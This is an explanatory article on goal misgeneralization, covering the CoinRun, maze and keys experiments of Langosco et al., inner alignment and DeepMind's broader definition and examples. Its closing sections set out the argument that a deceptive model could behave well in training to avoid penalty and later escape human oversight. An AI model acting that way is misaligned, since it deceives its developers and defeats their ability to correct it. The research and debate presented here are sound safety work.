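# "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" (Langosco et al., ICML 2022) and DeepMind's follow-up

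## The failure the paper identified and its relation to inner alignment

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained machine learning system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, even though the feedback it received in training was correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) presented the first deliberate demonstrations of this failure. Later that year, *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022), from Google's DeepMind, extended the idea to systems trained by methods other than reinforcement learning.

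Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent repeatedly observes its surroundings and picks an action based on what it observes, following a rule called its policy. The designers write a reward function, which assigns a number to what happens at each step. Over many attempts, training adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

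In the paper's best-known experiment, the agent plays CoinRun, a simple video game. It starts at the left end of a level, has to get past obstacles and enemies, and earns its reward by touching a coin. Throughout training, the coin was at the far right end. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the trained agent still ran and jumped competently, but it usually went past the coin and continued to the end of the level.

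Moving the coin is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system trained on and those it meets later, which are called "out-of-distribution". The intended objective, which the reward correctly expressed, was to get the coin. The behavioral objective, the goal the agent appears to pursue, was to reach the right-hand end. This was a proxy for the intended objective because the two coincided in every training level, but they no longer did once the coin was moved. The reward could not favor one goal over the other in training, because an agent pursuing either would have collected the same coins. Which goal the agent learned therefore depended on inductive bias, the tendency of a model and its training method to settle on one solution over others that fit the data equally well.

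### Losing competence, pursuing the wrong goal, gaming the reward

Most earlier work on how agents cope with new situations looked at capability generalization failures, in which the agent stops doing anything sensible, as a CoinRun agent would if it got stuck against the first wall. The agent that runs past the coin can still get through a level as well as before, which is why Langosco and colleagues wanted a separate name for this failure.

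The separation matters in practice because an inept agent can cause accidents, but a competent one can use its abilities to bring about outcomes an inept one would never reach. The usual remedies may also make things worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of an agent that plans with two learned parts, a transition model that predicts the results of each action and a reward model that scores them. Better predictions should fix much of the agent's incompetence, but if the reward model is systematically biased, they also make the agent better at bringing about the wrong outcomes.

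Specification gaming is a different problem from goal misgeneralization. Suppose the designers had wanted the agent to collect coins but had carelessly written a reward for reaching the end of the level. The agent would still run past a moved coin, but it would earn full reward for doing so, and the fault would lie in the reward the designers wrote. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two problems by how well the agent does on the training reward. An agent that games its specification does well on that reward, while an agent that misgeneralizes does well in training but poorly after the shift. Shah and colleagues distinguish them by the feedback, which is wrong in specification gaming but only underspecified in goal misgeneralization, since several goals fit all of it.

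Because the CoinRun reward function has no bug, a designer has to fix the agent by changing what it experiences or what the training method tends to learn. Designers can also specify a goal badly and then get a system that generalizes badly even from that goal, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out.

### Inner alignment in 2019

The idea predates the experiments. In June 2019, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* what happens when training produces a model that is itself an optimizer. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. A training procedure fits this definition because it searches through settings of a neural network. They call it the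 base optimizer, and its criterion the base objective. In reinforcement learning, the base objective is generally the expected total reward.

The trained network might sometimes also fit the definition, for instance because it runs its own planning algorithm. It is then a mesa-optimizer, and the criterion it uses to choose among plans is its mesa-objective. The term was coined as a counterpart to "meta", with "mesa" meaning below. The mesa-objective is whatever the training procedure happened to find that performed well, not something a programmer wrote.

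The inner alignment problem, in its original, narrow sense, is to close the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective, while the outer alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and what the programmers want. Both definitions presuppose objectives, but only inner alignment depends on what happens inside the trained model. Hubinger and colleagues argue that nobody can tell from behavior alone whether a system is an optimizer. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but does not search for anything, since the designer did the searching. They formally define a separate notion, the behavioral objective, as what perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain a system's observed actions.

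They also described, as a thought experiment, almost exactly what CoinRun would later show. An agent learns to find doors in mazes, and all the doors in training happen to be red. Its reward is

O_base = 1 if it reaches a door, 0 otherwise,

and on the training mazes this is equivalent to

O_alt = 1 if it reaches something red, 0 otherwise.

Suppose the agent is then tested in mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. If it finds the blue doors, it is "robustly aligned". If it navigates skillfully to the red objects, it is "pseudo-aligned", and its capabilities have generalized but its objective has not. Hubinger and colleagues wrote this about mesa-optimizers, but the maze example does not require one, and much of the later argument about terminology grew out of that.

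### From forum posts to a conference paper

Hubinger then posted a request for experiments on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research. Within days, in 2019, Matthew Barnett proposed one in which an agent moves through a maze of keys and chests and earns reward for each chest it opens, which uses up a key. In training, keys are scarce and chests are plentiful, so collecting every key helps the agent earn more reward. In testing, keys are plentiful and chests are scarce, and an agent that had learned to value keys would keep hoarding them. Barnett compared this to the human appetite for calories, which served people well when food was scarce.

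Hubinger's fuller proposal was a maze with a green arrow marking the exit, which the experimenter would later move. He objected to his own plan that if a researcher builds two rewards to be identical in training, nobody should be very surprised when the agent follows the wrong one. He wanted an environment natural enough to show that the problem also occurs outside such constructions. CoinRun partly answers this objection, because the coin sits at the end of the level in the ordinary game and the researchers altered only the test levels.

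The experiments came out of AI Safety Camp, a program that forms teams for AI safety research projects. Jack Koch and Lauro Langosco had independently proposed demonstrating the failure, and they worked with Jacob Pfau, James Le and Lee Sharkey. Sharkey suggested using Procgen, a set of games that generate new levels automatically, and came up with the CoinRun demonstration. The group posted a preprint, "Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning", in May 2021.

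David Krueger joined after that preprint. He proposed a formal definition of the failure and did much of the rewriting. The new name came from Rohin Shah, who was later first author of the DeepMind paper. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) published the paper in July 2022 with five authors, Langosco, Koch, Sharkey, Pfau and Krueger. A sixth author, Laurent Orseau, ran the experiment that tests the formal definition. He is listed only on the arXiv version because he joined after the conference's deadline for naming authors.

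Krueger was then an assistant professor at the University of Cambridge. His group there, the Krueger AI Safety Lab (KASL), worked on both technical and governance questions (recruitment notice, *Krueger Lab AI Safety Internship 2024*), and was still recruiting at Cambridge in January 2024. Krueger is now an assistant professor at the Université de Montréal and a core member of the Quebec AI institute Mila (Mila, *David Scott Krueger*). He also heads Evitable, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk (Manifund profile, *David Krueger*).

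### Two framings of the same worry

The 2021 preprint used the term "objective robustness", though its authors had come to the subject through inner alignment, because "inner alignment" had two meanings by then. In his maze proposal, Hubinger had defined an inner alignment failure broadly, as capabilities generalizing when the objective does not, but he added that this would need a model doing some kind of internal search. Shah disagreed in the comments, arguing that a model can learn heuristics that look nothing like search and still work competently in new situations. An observer can attribute a goal to such a model by taking what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means making sense of a system's behavior by treating it as if it had goals.

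In 2020 Hubinger adopted the narrow definition of "inner alignment", applying the term only to mesa-optimizers, and called the broader property "objective robustness". Under his definitions, an inner-aligned mesa-optimizer is also objective-robust, but a model with no internal search can be objective-robust even though inner alignment does not apply to it.

Koch and Langosco described the two approaches in a 2021 companion post. The objective-focused approach, which they trace to Hubinger and colleagues, concerns what objective the model has. Developers first specify an objective that would be right in every situation, then make sure the model adopts it. Shah's generalization-focused approach concerns only how the model behaves. Developers first get the behavior they want in the training situations, then make sure the model's behavior stays acceptable everywhere else. On this view, "outer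 alignment" is a weaker requirement. The reward has to encourage good behavior only in the training situations, because the rewards an agent would have received in situations it never met don't affect the agent that training produces.

Koch and Langosco found a problem with the objective-focused approach that also affects their own distinction between losing competence and pursuing the wrong goal. Perfect inverse reinforcement learning can find an objective for any behavior. An agent stuck against a wall is then excellent at being stuck against a wall, so no agent ever fails at its own behavioral objective. Measuring competence against the training reward creates the opposite problem, because every incompetent agent then also has the wrong objective. One could try to correct for the agent's mistakes before inferring its goal, but nobody has a clear rule for telling a mistake from an odd preference.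 A reader of the post asked for an example of a capability failure that was not also an objective failure.

One could likewise say that the coin agent never acquired the capability of pursuing coins. Koch and Langosco conceded this but replied that it is more natural to say the agent has a robust ability to avoid obstacles and get through levels, which it has learned to use to reach the end. They settled for a spectrum with clear cases at either end. Their reading seems right for CoinRun, where hardly anyone would call the agent incompetent, but "more natural" is a weak basis for a technical category. This weakness helps explain why the 2022 paper added a formal test and why DeepMind's definition requires that the model also be capable of the intended task.

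The authors expected the name "inner misalignment" to make many readers think of mesa-optimization. They did not want their agents mistaken for the first demonstration of a mesa-optimizer, and they said plainly that the agents were not one. They allowed that one could fairly call the results inner misalignment under Shah's framing. Shah strongly preferred that framing, but noted that his agreement was not independent evidence, since the post had drawn its account of the framing from his own talks and comments.

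### The dispute over categories

The two papers disagree about how goal misgeneralization relates to mesa-optimization. Langosco and colleagues treat them as distinct and hold that either can occur without the other. Shah and colleagues call mesa-optimization a type of goal misgeneralization in which the model runs an explicit search. They also equate goal misgeneralization with inner misalignment, which they define using three objectives. The ideal objective is what the designers wish for, the design objective is what they build into the system's scoring, and the revealed objective is the one that best describes what the system does. A gap between the ideal and design objectives is outer misalignment, or specification gaming, while a gap between the design and revealed objectives is inner misalignment, or goal misgeneralization.

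Under the 2019 definitions, Langosco and colleagues have the stronger case. A CoinRun agent that plans its route by internal search, with touching the coin as its mesa-objective, would go after the coin wherever it was placed. It would be a mesa-optimizer with the right goal. An agent that has only learned to press right and to jump when something is in the way would run past the coin, but it is not a mesa-optimizer because it does no search. DeepMind's sentence works as shorthand for mesa-optimizers with the wrong objective, but it is false of mesa-optimizers in general.

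Whether the agent searches internally matters less for the argument that it is dangerous than for predicting what it will do. A commenter on Barnett's post asked in 2019 why anyone should care about internal search, when the case for danger needs only competent action towards the wrong end. Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimizer to keep pursuing its mesa-objective under distribution shift, because it computes its actions from that objective. If they are right, finding the objective inside a model would help researchers a good deal in predicting what it will do in untested situations. Koch and Langosco raised the possibility that powerful systems will run on a complicated mix of heuristics, in which case looking for their objective may not help much. Either mechanism could produce the coin agent's run to the end of the level.

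## The Cambridge experiments and the formal test

Langosco and colleagues modified Procgen games for their demonstrations. An agent can't do well in these games by memorizing a sequence of moves, because it keeps encountering new levels. Test levels normally come from the same distribution as training levels, but the researchers changed one thing between the two. Except in their experiments on varied training, no agent encountered the changed condition before its test.

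Each agent was a neural network without memory that chose every action using only the pixels currently on the screen. The researchers trained each agent with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels. One training run took about 30 hours on a graphics processor. Langosco and colleagues report that the failures were consistent across ten random seeds, meaning ten repetitions that differed only in their random choices.

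### The four games

The only reward in CoinRun is 10 for touching the coin, which also ends the attempt. The coin was next to the wall at the right-hand end of the level in training and at a random reachable spot in testing, where the agent generally ran past it. Langosco and colleagues also tested a CoinRun agent that other researchers had trained and published, and it did the same, so the failure was not specific to one team's training runs. For comparison, they produced a capability failure in the same game by changing the contrast of the image the agent received.

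Maze I adapts Hubinger's proposal. The agent is a mouse that earns reward by reaching a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. In testing, it could be anywhere in the maze, but the agent still went to the top right corner.

In Maze II the target, a yellow diagonal line, appeared at random places during training as well as testing, so the agent could not learn to rely on its position. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, which forced the agent to match either the color or the shape. It occasionally got stuck in a corner, but otherwise it usually chose the gem (89% of the time, n=102, leaving out cases where it had to cross the red line to get there). Choosing the gem is a failure if the designer meant "line" but correct generalization if the designer meant "yellow thing", and the training reward is consistent with both. Maze II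 is therefore better evidence about inductive bias than about agent failure.

In Keys and Chests, which Barnett proposed, the agent spends keys to open chests for reward. The researchers built it from the Procgen game Heist. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, and the ratio was reversed in testing. The agent then went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the attempt trying to collect the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only show how many keys it is carrying, while chests remained unopened.

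This game differs from the other three because collecting keys was never a perfect stand-in for opening chests, even in training. It is also harder to judge how much the agent's preference for keys hurts its performance, because an agent that picks up every key and then opens every chest still earns the full reward, only later. Langosco and colleagues report much lower reward on the test levels than on the training levels, but the maximum possible reward may also differ between the two.

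### Reading a goal from behavior

The researchers inferred each of these goals from the agent's behavior, which usually fits more than one goal. The CoinRun agent, for example, could have been trying to move right or to reach a tall wall. The researchers argued that they only needed to show a plausible wrong goal. Even so, they wrote in the conference paper that the CoinRun result "demonstrates" that the agent had learned to move right. In a later version, they wrote "suggests" instead.

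Later work on the mazes supports the softer wording. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied 15 networks that the Cambridge team had trained with the cheese placed randomly inside a square region in the top right corner. The regions ranged from a single square to 15 by 15. The researchers concentrated on the network trained with the 5-by-5 region and ran it in about 5,000 mazes where the cheese was outside that region and the routes to the cheese and the corner split.

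The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. A statistical model that used three distances in the maze correctly predicted whether it would 82.4% of the time, and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after allowing for the number of steps. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals that depend on context, so it tends to go for nearby cheese and otherwise heads towards the corner.

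They also found that 11 of the 128 channels in one of the network's middle layers track where the cheese is. They replaced the values in those channels with values recorded in a different maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The network therefore still responded to the cheese's location, even though it often went elsewhere. "Go to the top right corner" is at best a rough summary of what this network learned, though the network that trained with the cheese in one fixed spot may be simpler.

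### More varied training

Langosco and colleagues tested how easily training could remove the failure by training a series of CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in 0% to 20% of levels. Randomizing just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and more randomization reduced it further. A reader of the 2021 results estimated that the first 2% had cut failures to about a third. The reader also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often when more levels had a randomly placed coin, and wondered whether the agents had learned that running right was not enough without getting good at anything more complicated.

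Maze I was harder to fix. The researchers placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner and trained agents on increasingly large regions, up to size 16. Agents trained on larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, because going to the corner was by then no longer a reliable way to find the cheese. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilt this maze as "Cheese in the Corner" to test a remedy.

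The way the researchers varied the training may not explain the difference. A randomized CoinRun level could have its coin anywhere, just as in the test, while the cheese always stayed within its region. But when Shah and colleagues replicated CoinRun at DeepMind, they also kept the coins within a region, and a small region was enough. Their agent trained with coins only at the end of the level ran past coins placed elsewhere. An agent trained with coins spread across the last 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere, including in the first 80%, where it had never seen one.

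The game itself or the training, or both, may explain why CoinRun needed so little variety. DeepMind used a different algorithm, V-MPO, gave its network a memory, and drew on almost 100 million levels instead of 100,000. It averaged its results over 10 seeds and tested each trained agent on 1,000 attempts. The replication shows that the CoinRun failure doesn't depend on PPO or on a network without memory, but we can't tell from it which of the differences made the remedy work so well.

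DeepMind also made the coin invisible to test whether its original agent responded to it at all. The agent's average reward was almost the same, which suggests that it only ever collected a misplaced coin by accident. In the Cambridge experiments, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it. Their agents missed it somewhat less often than that, even when no training level had a randomly placed coin. "Ignores the coin" therefore describes the DeepMind agent better than the Cambridge agents, which seem to have had a weak tendency to move toward it.

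### The actor and the critic

PPO trains two outputs that share most of one network. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation. During training, the critic's estimates help determine whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, and PPO adjusts the actor accordingly. But the actor doesn't use these estimates when it picks an action, so its choices can conflict with them.

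Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. High estimates there were reasonable on the training levels, where reaching the end wall always meant reaching the coin. The researchers also mapped which pixels affected the estimate most. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, though they acknowledged that the coin might still have had some influence.

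They then made the end wall permeable. Every time the actor reached the wall (n=114), it went through and kept moving right, although the critic's value estimate typically peaked just before the wall. An actor seeking what the critic rated highest should have stopped at the wall, or gone back to it after passing through. This suggests that the actor learned to "move right" rather than "move to the wall". The researchers call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

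Langosco et al. infer that an agent could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the right one. That seems plausible, given how far the agent and critic diverged here, but the experiment didn't test it, because this critic had also learned the wrong goal.

### Whether "wrong goal" means anything

All of this assumes that the agents have goals. But any behavior is optimal for some objective, a point already made in the 2021 discussion of terminology, so "it pursued the wrong goal" may mean no more than "it earned little reward".

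*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses a test from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). Orseau, McGill and Legg accept that any system can be described either as a device that reacts to its inputs according to a fixed rule or as an agent that acts to achieve a goal, so they compare how well each description explains the system's behavior. Newton's laws directly predict the path of a falling stone, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the curve of its path unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case because both descriptions are about equally simple. A device description of the network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo is a long list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal.

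To make this precise, Langosco and colleagues write τ for a trajectory, which is a record of what happened during an attempt, and define two probabilities:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d)

The first is the agent mixture. Each R is a possible objective, and its prior, η_agt(R), is how plausible the observer considers it before seeing any behavior. The term p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that a system pursuing R would produce the trajectory τ. The formula weights each probability by its prior and sums over all the objectives under consideration. The device mixture does the same with fixed rules d in place of objectives.

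By their Definition 2.1, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) holds on average for the trajectories it produces in the out-of-distribution test environment. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each behavioral objective:

η_agt(R | τ) ∝ p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

The priors resolve the objection. A system that makes 50 moves, each in one of four directions, can produce 4^50 possible sequences. For each sequence, one can invent an objective that rewards exactly that sequence, so one of these objectives will fit the behavior perfectly. But if they all start out equally plausible, that objective has a prior of 1 in 4^50, which is also the probability of producing the sequence by moving at random. It therefore explains the behavior no better than random movement does. "Reach this square" does better because it comes from a short list of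 objectives and accounts for many moves at once.

### The gridworld test

Orseau tried the definition on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. The possible objectives were to reach any one of the accessible squares, all equally plausible in advance. The model of an agent takes a best move towards its goal with probability 1 − ε and another move otherwise, and the calculation averages over all values of ε between 0 and 1. The devices react only to their last move and to the kind of square in front of them. Langosco and colleagues scripted four kinds of trajectory and got these results:

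| Trajectory | What the script does | −log p_agt(τ) | −log p_dev(τ) | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | Takes the shortest path to the usual goal | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | Takes the shortest path to the old goal after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | Moves at random for 50 steps, unless it hits a memorized path to the goal, which it then follows | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
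| Robust | Takes the shortest path to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The two middle columns of numbers are negative log-likelihoods, so a lower number means a better explanation. For the misgeneralizing trajectory, the agent description scores lower by 30 − 14.1 = 15.9. The logarithms are natural, so the odds in favor of "agent" are e^15.9 to one, or about 8 million to one. For the capability failure, the device description scores lower by 3, so the odds in favor of "device" are about 20 to one using these rounded figures, or 14 to one using the probability in the last column.

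But the device description doesn't explain the capability failure well. Guessing 50 moves at random among four directions gives a negative log-likelihood of 50 × ln 4, or about 69, and the device description does only about as well. It is still the better of the two because the agent description does slightly worse. Orseau and colleagues had found the same for a system that moved at random for 100 steps, which scored 141.64 as a device and 144.11 as an agent.

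The mixtures give the same result for the misgeneralizing and robust trajectories, since both head efficiently for a square. The trajectories differ only on the other half of the definition, low test reward, because the misgeneralizing policy ends up on a square that no longer gives a reward.

Running the test on scripted agents checks the formula, but it isn't evidence about the trained agents. The researchers wrote the scripts and designed the misgeneralizing one to imitate what they had seen in the mazes. They didn't run the test on the agents from CoinRun, the mazes or Keys and Chests, so the claim that those agents are goal-directed still rests on observing their behavior.

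The classification also depends on the priors, as Orseau and colleagues intended, since they define agency relative to an observer. If the observer's devices include every possible computer program, some of those programs work by pursuing goals. The device description can then be worse than the agent description by at most the penalty for specifying a program that runs agents. The choice of objectives matters just as much. In one of Orseau and colleagues' examples, a system heads for one target and then switches to another. It scored 64.49 as a device, 30.30 as an agent that may switch goals, and 92.14 as an agent that may not, where lower scores indicate a better fit. Langosco and colleagues did not include switching, so their settings could classify an agent that collects one key after another as a device, even though it is one of their examples of goal misgeneralization.

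They acknowledge that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large, complex environments. Multi-agent systems also don't fit naturally into the framework. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) later proposed a measure of how likely it is that a policy's score on a given objective was an accident, which compares the policy with the most random policies at every attainable level of performance. The basic form of this measure requires the observer to specify the objective first.

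## DeepMind's broader definition and its examples

The Cambridge test requires an observer to list the possible objectives and judge how plausible each one is. In October 2022, Shah and colleagues published a definition that instead depends on what a system does in a new situation and what developers could quickly get it to do there.

They start from ordinary machine learning. A model is a function f_θ that turns inputs into outputs, where θ stands for its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A scoring function s measures how well the model does on the training data. Two settings of the parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, may earn about the same training score,

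s(f_θ₁, D_train) ≈ s(f_θ₂, D_train),

but behave differently on D_test, the data the model meets later. Which one training produces then depends on inductive bias and on chance, such as the random numbers from which training starts.

This description also covers capability generalization failures, so Shah and colleagues add two terms. A model is capable of a task in some setting if developers can quickly tune it to do the task there, for instance with a little extra training or a better prompt. Its behavior is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the model is capable of the intended task but its behavior is consistent with some other goal and not the intended one.

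### Two readings of the same flight bookings

Suppose a program books flights for a traveler and learns her preferences from her past choices. It scores a flight by multiplying each of three features by a weight and adding the results. The features are the price in hundreds of dollars, the number of stops, and whether the flight is at night (1 or 0). The weights [−1, −5, −3] match her actual preferences, which are to avoid high prices, stops and night flights. The weights [1, −5, 2] also lower a flight's score for each stop, but they raise it for higher prices and night flights.

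| Flight | Cost, stops, night | Score with [−1, −5, −3] | Score with [1, −5, 2] |
|---|---|---|---|
| First past choice: she took | 4, 0, 0 | −4 | 4 |
| First past choice: she rejected | 3, 1, 0 | −8 | −2 |
| Second past choice: she took | 3, 0, 1 | −6 | 5 |
| Second past choice: she rejected | 2, 2, 0 | −12 | −8 |
| New flight A | 2, 0, 0 | −2 | 2 |
| New flight B | 6, 0, 1 | −9 | 8 |

Both sets of weights fit her two past choices, because she took the nonstop flight each time and five points per stop outweigh the other differences. The new flights are both nonstop, so only price and time of day affect which one scores higher. The $200 daytime flight scores 7 points higher under the correct weights, while the $600 night flight scores 6 points higher under the other weights.

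All the feedback the traveler gave the program was correct, but her choices never showed how she felt about price or night flights when stops were equal. If the program learned the weights [1, −5, 2], it would competently book expensive night flights for her. It would also meet DeepMind's capability condition, since watching her choose once between flights A and B would be enough to rule those weights out.

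### What the definition adds

DeepMind's definition applies to this program because the definition requires only a learning system, a training score and a later situation. The program was not trained by reinforcement learning and has no policy that acts over many steps, which the Cambridge definition requires.

DeepMind's definition also adds a capability condition. Suppose a CoinRun agent that never learned to move left meets a level where the coin is behind it. It runs efficiently to the end wall and earns nothing, so it could satisfy the Cambridge definition. Under DeepMind's definition, it has misgeneralized its goal only if a little retraining would get it to turn back. The agent stuck against a wall has a capability failure, because no quick tuning will get it through the level.

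DeepMind's definition is simpler to apply than the agents-and-devices calculation, but vaguer. Shah and colleagues set no threshold for "quickly", and because any behavior fits some goal, the observer has to accept only goals that seem natural. The Cambridge priors quantify that judgment, which DeepMind's definition leaves informal.

### Shields and trees

Besides replicating CoinRun, DeepMind presented five main examples. In one, Monster Gridworld, an agent earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it. The agent can also pick up shields, which earn no points. If a monster catches an agent with a shield, the monster dies and the agent loses the shield instead of a point.

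The researchers trained an agent on episodes of 25 steps and tested it on episodes of 200. Monsters usually remain after 25 steps, so collecting shields is sensible throughout training. In the longer episodes, the agent eventually got rid of all the monsters and should then have collected only apples, but it kept collecting large numbers of shields. Videos from Shah and colleagues show that an agent trained on 100-step episodes switched almost entirely to apples once the monsters were gone, so the game was not too hard to learn.

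In Tree Gridworld, the agent earns reward by chopping trees and keeps learning for as long as it runs, with no separate test phase. Trees grow back faster when more of them are standing, so the best policy is to chop slowly enough for the forest to renew itself. At first the agent is too clumsy to do the forest much harm, and chopping as fast as possible is a good strategy. As it improves, the same strategy wipes out the trees, so the agent's own growing skill causes the distribution shift.

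This example shows that goal misgeneralization can be a problem even for systems that never stop learning. Such a system chooses each action based on what it has learned so far, and some actions do damage before it can learn from them. In DeepMind's version, the trees eventually return and the agent learns to chop sustainably, but it could never recover if the trees' extinction were permanent.

### A language model that always asks a question

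One of DeepMind's examples uses its language model Gopher and involves no reinforcement learning. The researchers used few-shot learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. Gopher had to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3 after asking the user for the values of the unknowns. According to *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022), the prompt contained ten worked examples with two unknowns each.

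Gopher handled one or three unknowns, although neither number appeared in the examples. With no unknowns, it still produced a redundant question before the answer, such as "What's 6?" The examples fit both the rule "ask for whatever you need" and the rule "ask at least one question, then answer". Gopher's success with one and three unknowns makes general confusion an unlikely explanation for the redundant question. The harm is trivial, but the example shows that the failure can arise from a ten-line prompt as well as from millions of steps in a game.

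### Following the wrong leader

Shah and colleagues did not design their other two examples to show the failure. One came from earlier DeepMind research on cultural transmission, or how agents learn by watching others. An agent in a simulated 3D world has to visit colored spheres in a particular order, gaining reward for each correct sphere and losing reward for each wrong one. In training, it had an expert partner that knew the order but sometimes disappeared partway through an episode. The agent learned to follow the expert and did about as well.

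The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in the worst possible order. The agent followed it anyway and scored far worse than an agent that moved at random. An agent that had just lost its skills would not score that low, so the result is good evidence that the agent was still competent.

The agent could also observe its reward, so it had the information it needed to notice its mistake. This did not help, presumably because following the expert had rarely led to a penalty during training, so the agent had little reason to learn what a penalty meant. At test time, the agent could observe the reward but was not retrained on it.

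### InstructGPT and the problem of classification

Shah and colleagues call the last example, InstructGPT, only a possible case of goal misgeneralization. OpenAI trained this language model on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but the model would still explain in detail how best to rob a grocery store. It seems to have learned to be informative even when it should not be.

But OpenAI had told the people who rated answers during training to put helpfulness ahead of the other two criteria, so they may have rewarded harmful answers. If they did, the model was doing what its feedback encouraged, which is specification gaming. The DeepMind researchers asked InstructGPT's developers, who guessed that the ratings would have varied between raters.

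One way to decide is to ask whether the raters would have preferred a polite refusal. If so, the model misgeneralized; if not, the feedback was wrong. Nobody recorded what the raters would have preferred, and Shah and colleagues expect such questions to get harder as systems and their training data grow more complicated. It is easy to establish that feedback was correct when the goal is a coin in a video game, but much harder when the feedback consists of thousands of human judgments.

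### How much the examples show

The researchers built many of these examples to exhibit the failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how likely it is in practice. Monster Gridworld needed a lot of adjustment. In an early version, the agent ran away from the monsters instead of collecting shields, so the researchers made the monsters faster than the agent. In another version, the agent never learned to plan a path competently.

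The DeepMind researchers meant Tree Gridworld to show the shield problem in an agent that never stops learning. They removed the shields because they could not find an algorithm that learned to collect them there. The Gopher example, by contrast, worked immediately.

Other attempts to find examples with language models failed. The researchers thought a model that summarized news articles might learn to include real-world facts in its summaries, and then invent some when summarizing an essay that contained none. The model did sometimes make up facts, but overall its behavior was odd rather than a competent pursuit of the wrong goal. The researchers left this example out based on an informal judgment about natural goals that their definition doesn't spell out.

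*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) finds that the examples available at the time conclusively show goal misgeneralization only in behavior, and that goal misgeneralization is often hard to tell from a loss of capability. It also allows that the distinction may not matter for a sufficiently capable system, which would be misaligned in practice whatever its internal representations looked like.

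### From identical behavior to catastrophe

None of these agents did serious harm, but Shah and colleagues argue that the same mechanism could lead to a catastrophe with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. They compare two possible systems of this kind. The intended model does what its designers want, while the deceptive model has some other goal but is smart enough to know that its designers will penalize it for acting against their wishes.

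The argument's first premise is that an advanced system will understand what its designers want and how they respond to bad behavior. This seems the easiest to accept, since such a system would need to understand people to be useful.

It also assumes that good behavior during training serves the deceptive model's goal. The goal must therefore extend beyond the current task, so that the model gains something later by complying now. An agent whose only goal is to reach the end of the current level would gain nothing later by complying. The examples don't directly support this assumption, because none of the systems in them appears to plan for a time after training.

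If both assumptions hold, the two models can behave identically in training and get the same score. Better feedback on that behavior will not distinguish them, because the deceptive model does exactly what the feedback rewards. Inductive bias then determines which one training produces. This step shows that a deceptive model is possible but does not establish how probable it is.

The last premise is that after training, once the deceptive model can act without being penalized, it tries to escape human oversight and pursue its own goal. This ends in catastrophe only if the model is powerful enough to succeed.

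Moving the coin was enough to expose the CoinRun agent's wrong goal. The deceptive model is harder to detect because it behaves well to avoid a penalty. More varied training helps against it only if the model can't tell training from a real opportunity to misbehave, or if the variety changes which goal it learns.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that goals will misgeneralize to some degree, but argues that no known example is nearly as severe as the catastrophe argument requires. He notes that many of the examples involve very simple systems, and expects misgeneralization to become rarer and milder as systems grow more capable and train in more varied environments. He points out that a language model can easily explain why hoarding keys and ignoring chests would be a mistake, as GPT-4o did when he asked it.

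Thorstad is right about severity. His test is weaker evidence, because a deceptive model would give the same answer. The argument assumes that such a model knows what its designers want. Thorstad's case would be stronger with evidence that models that understand human wishes also tend to adopt them.

### DeepMind's later use of the concept

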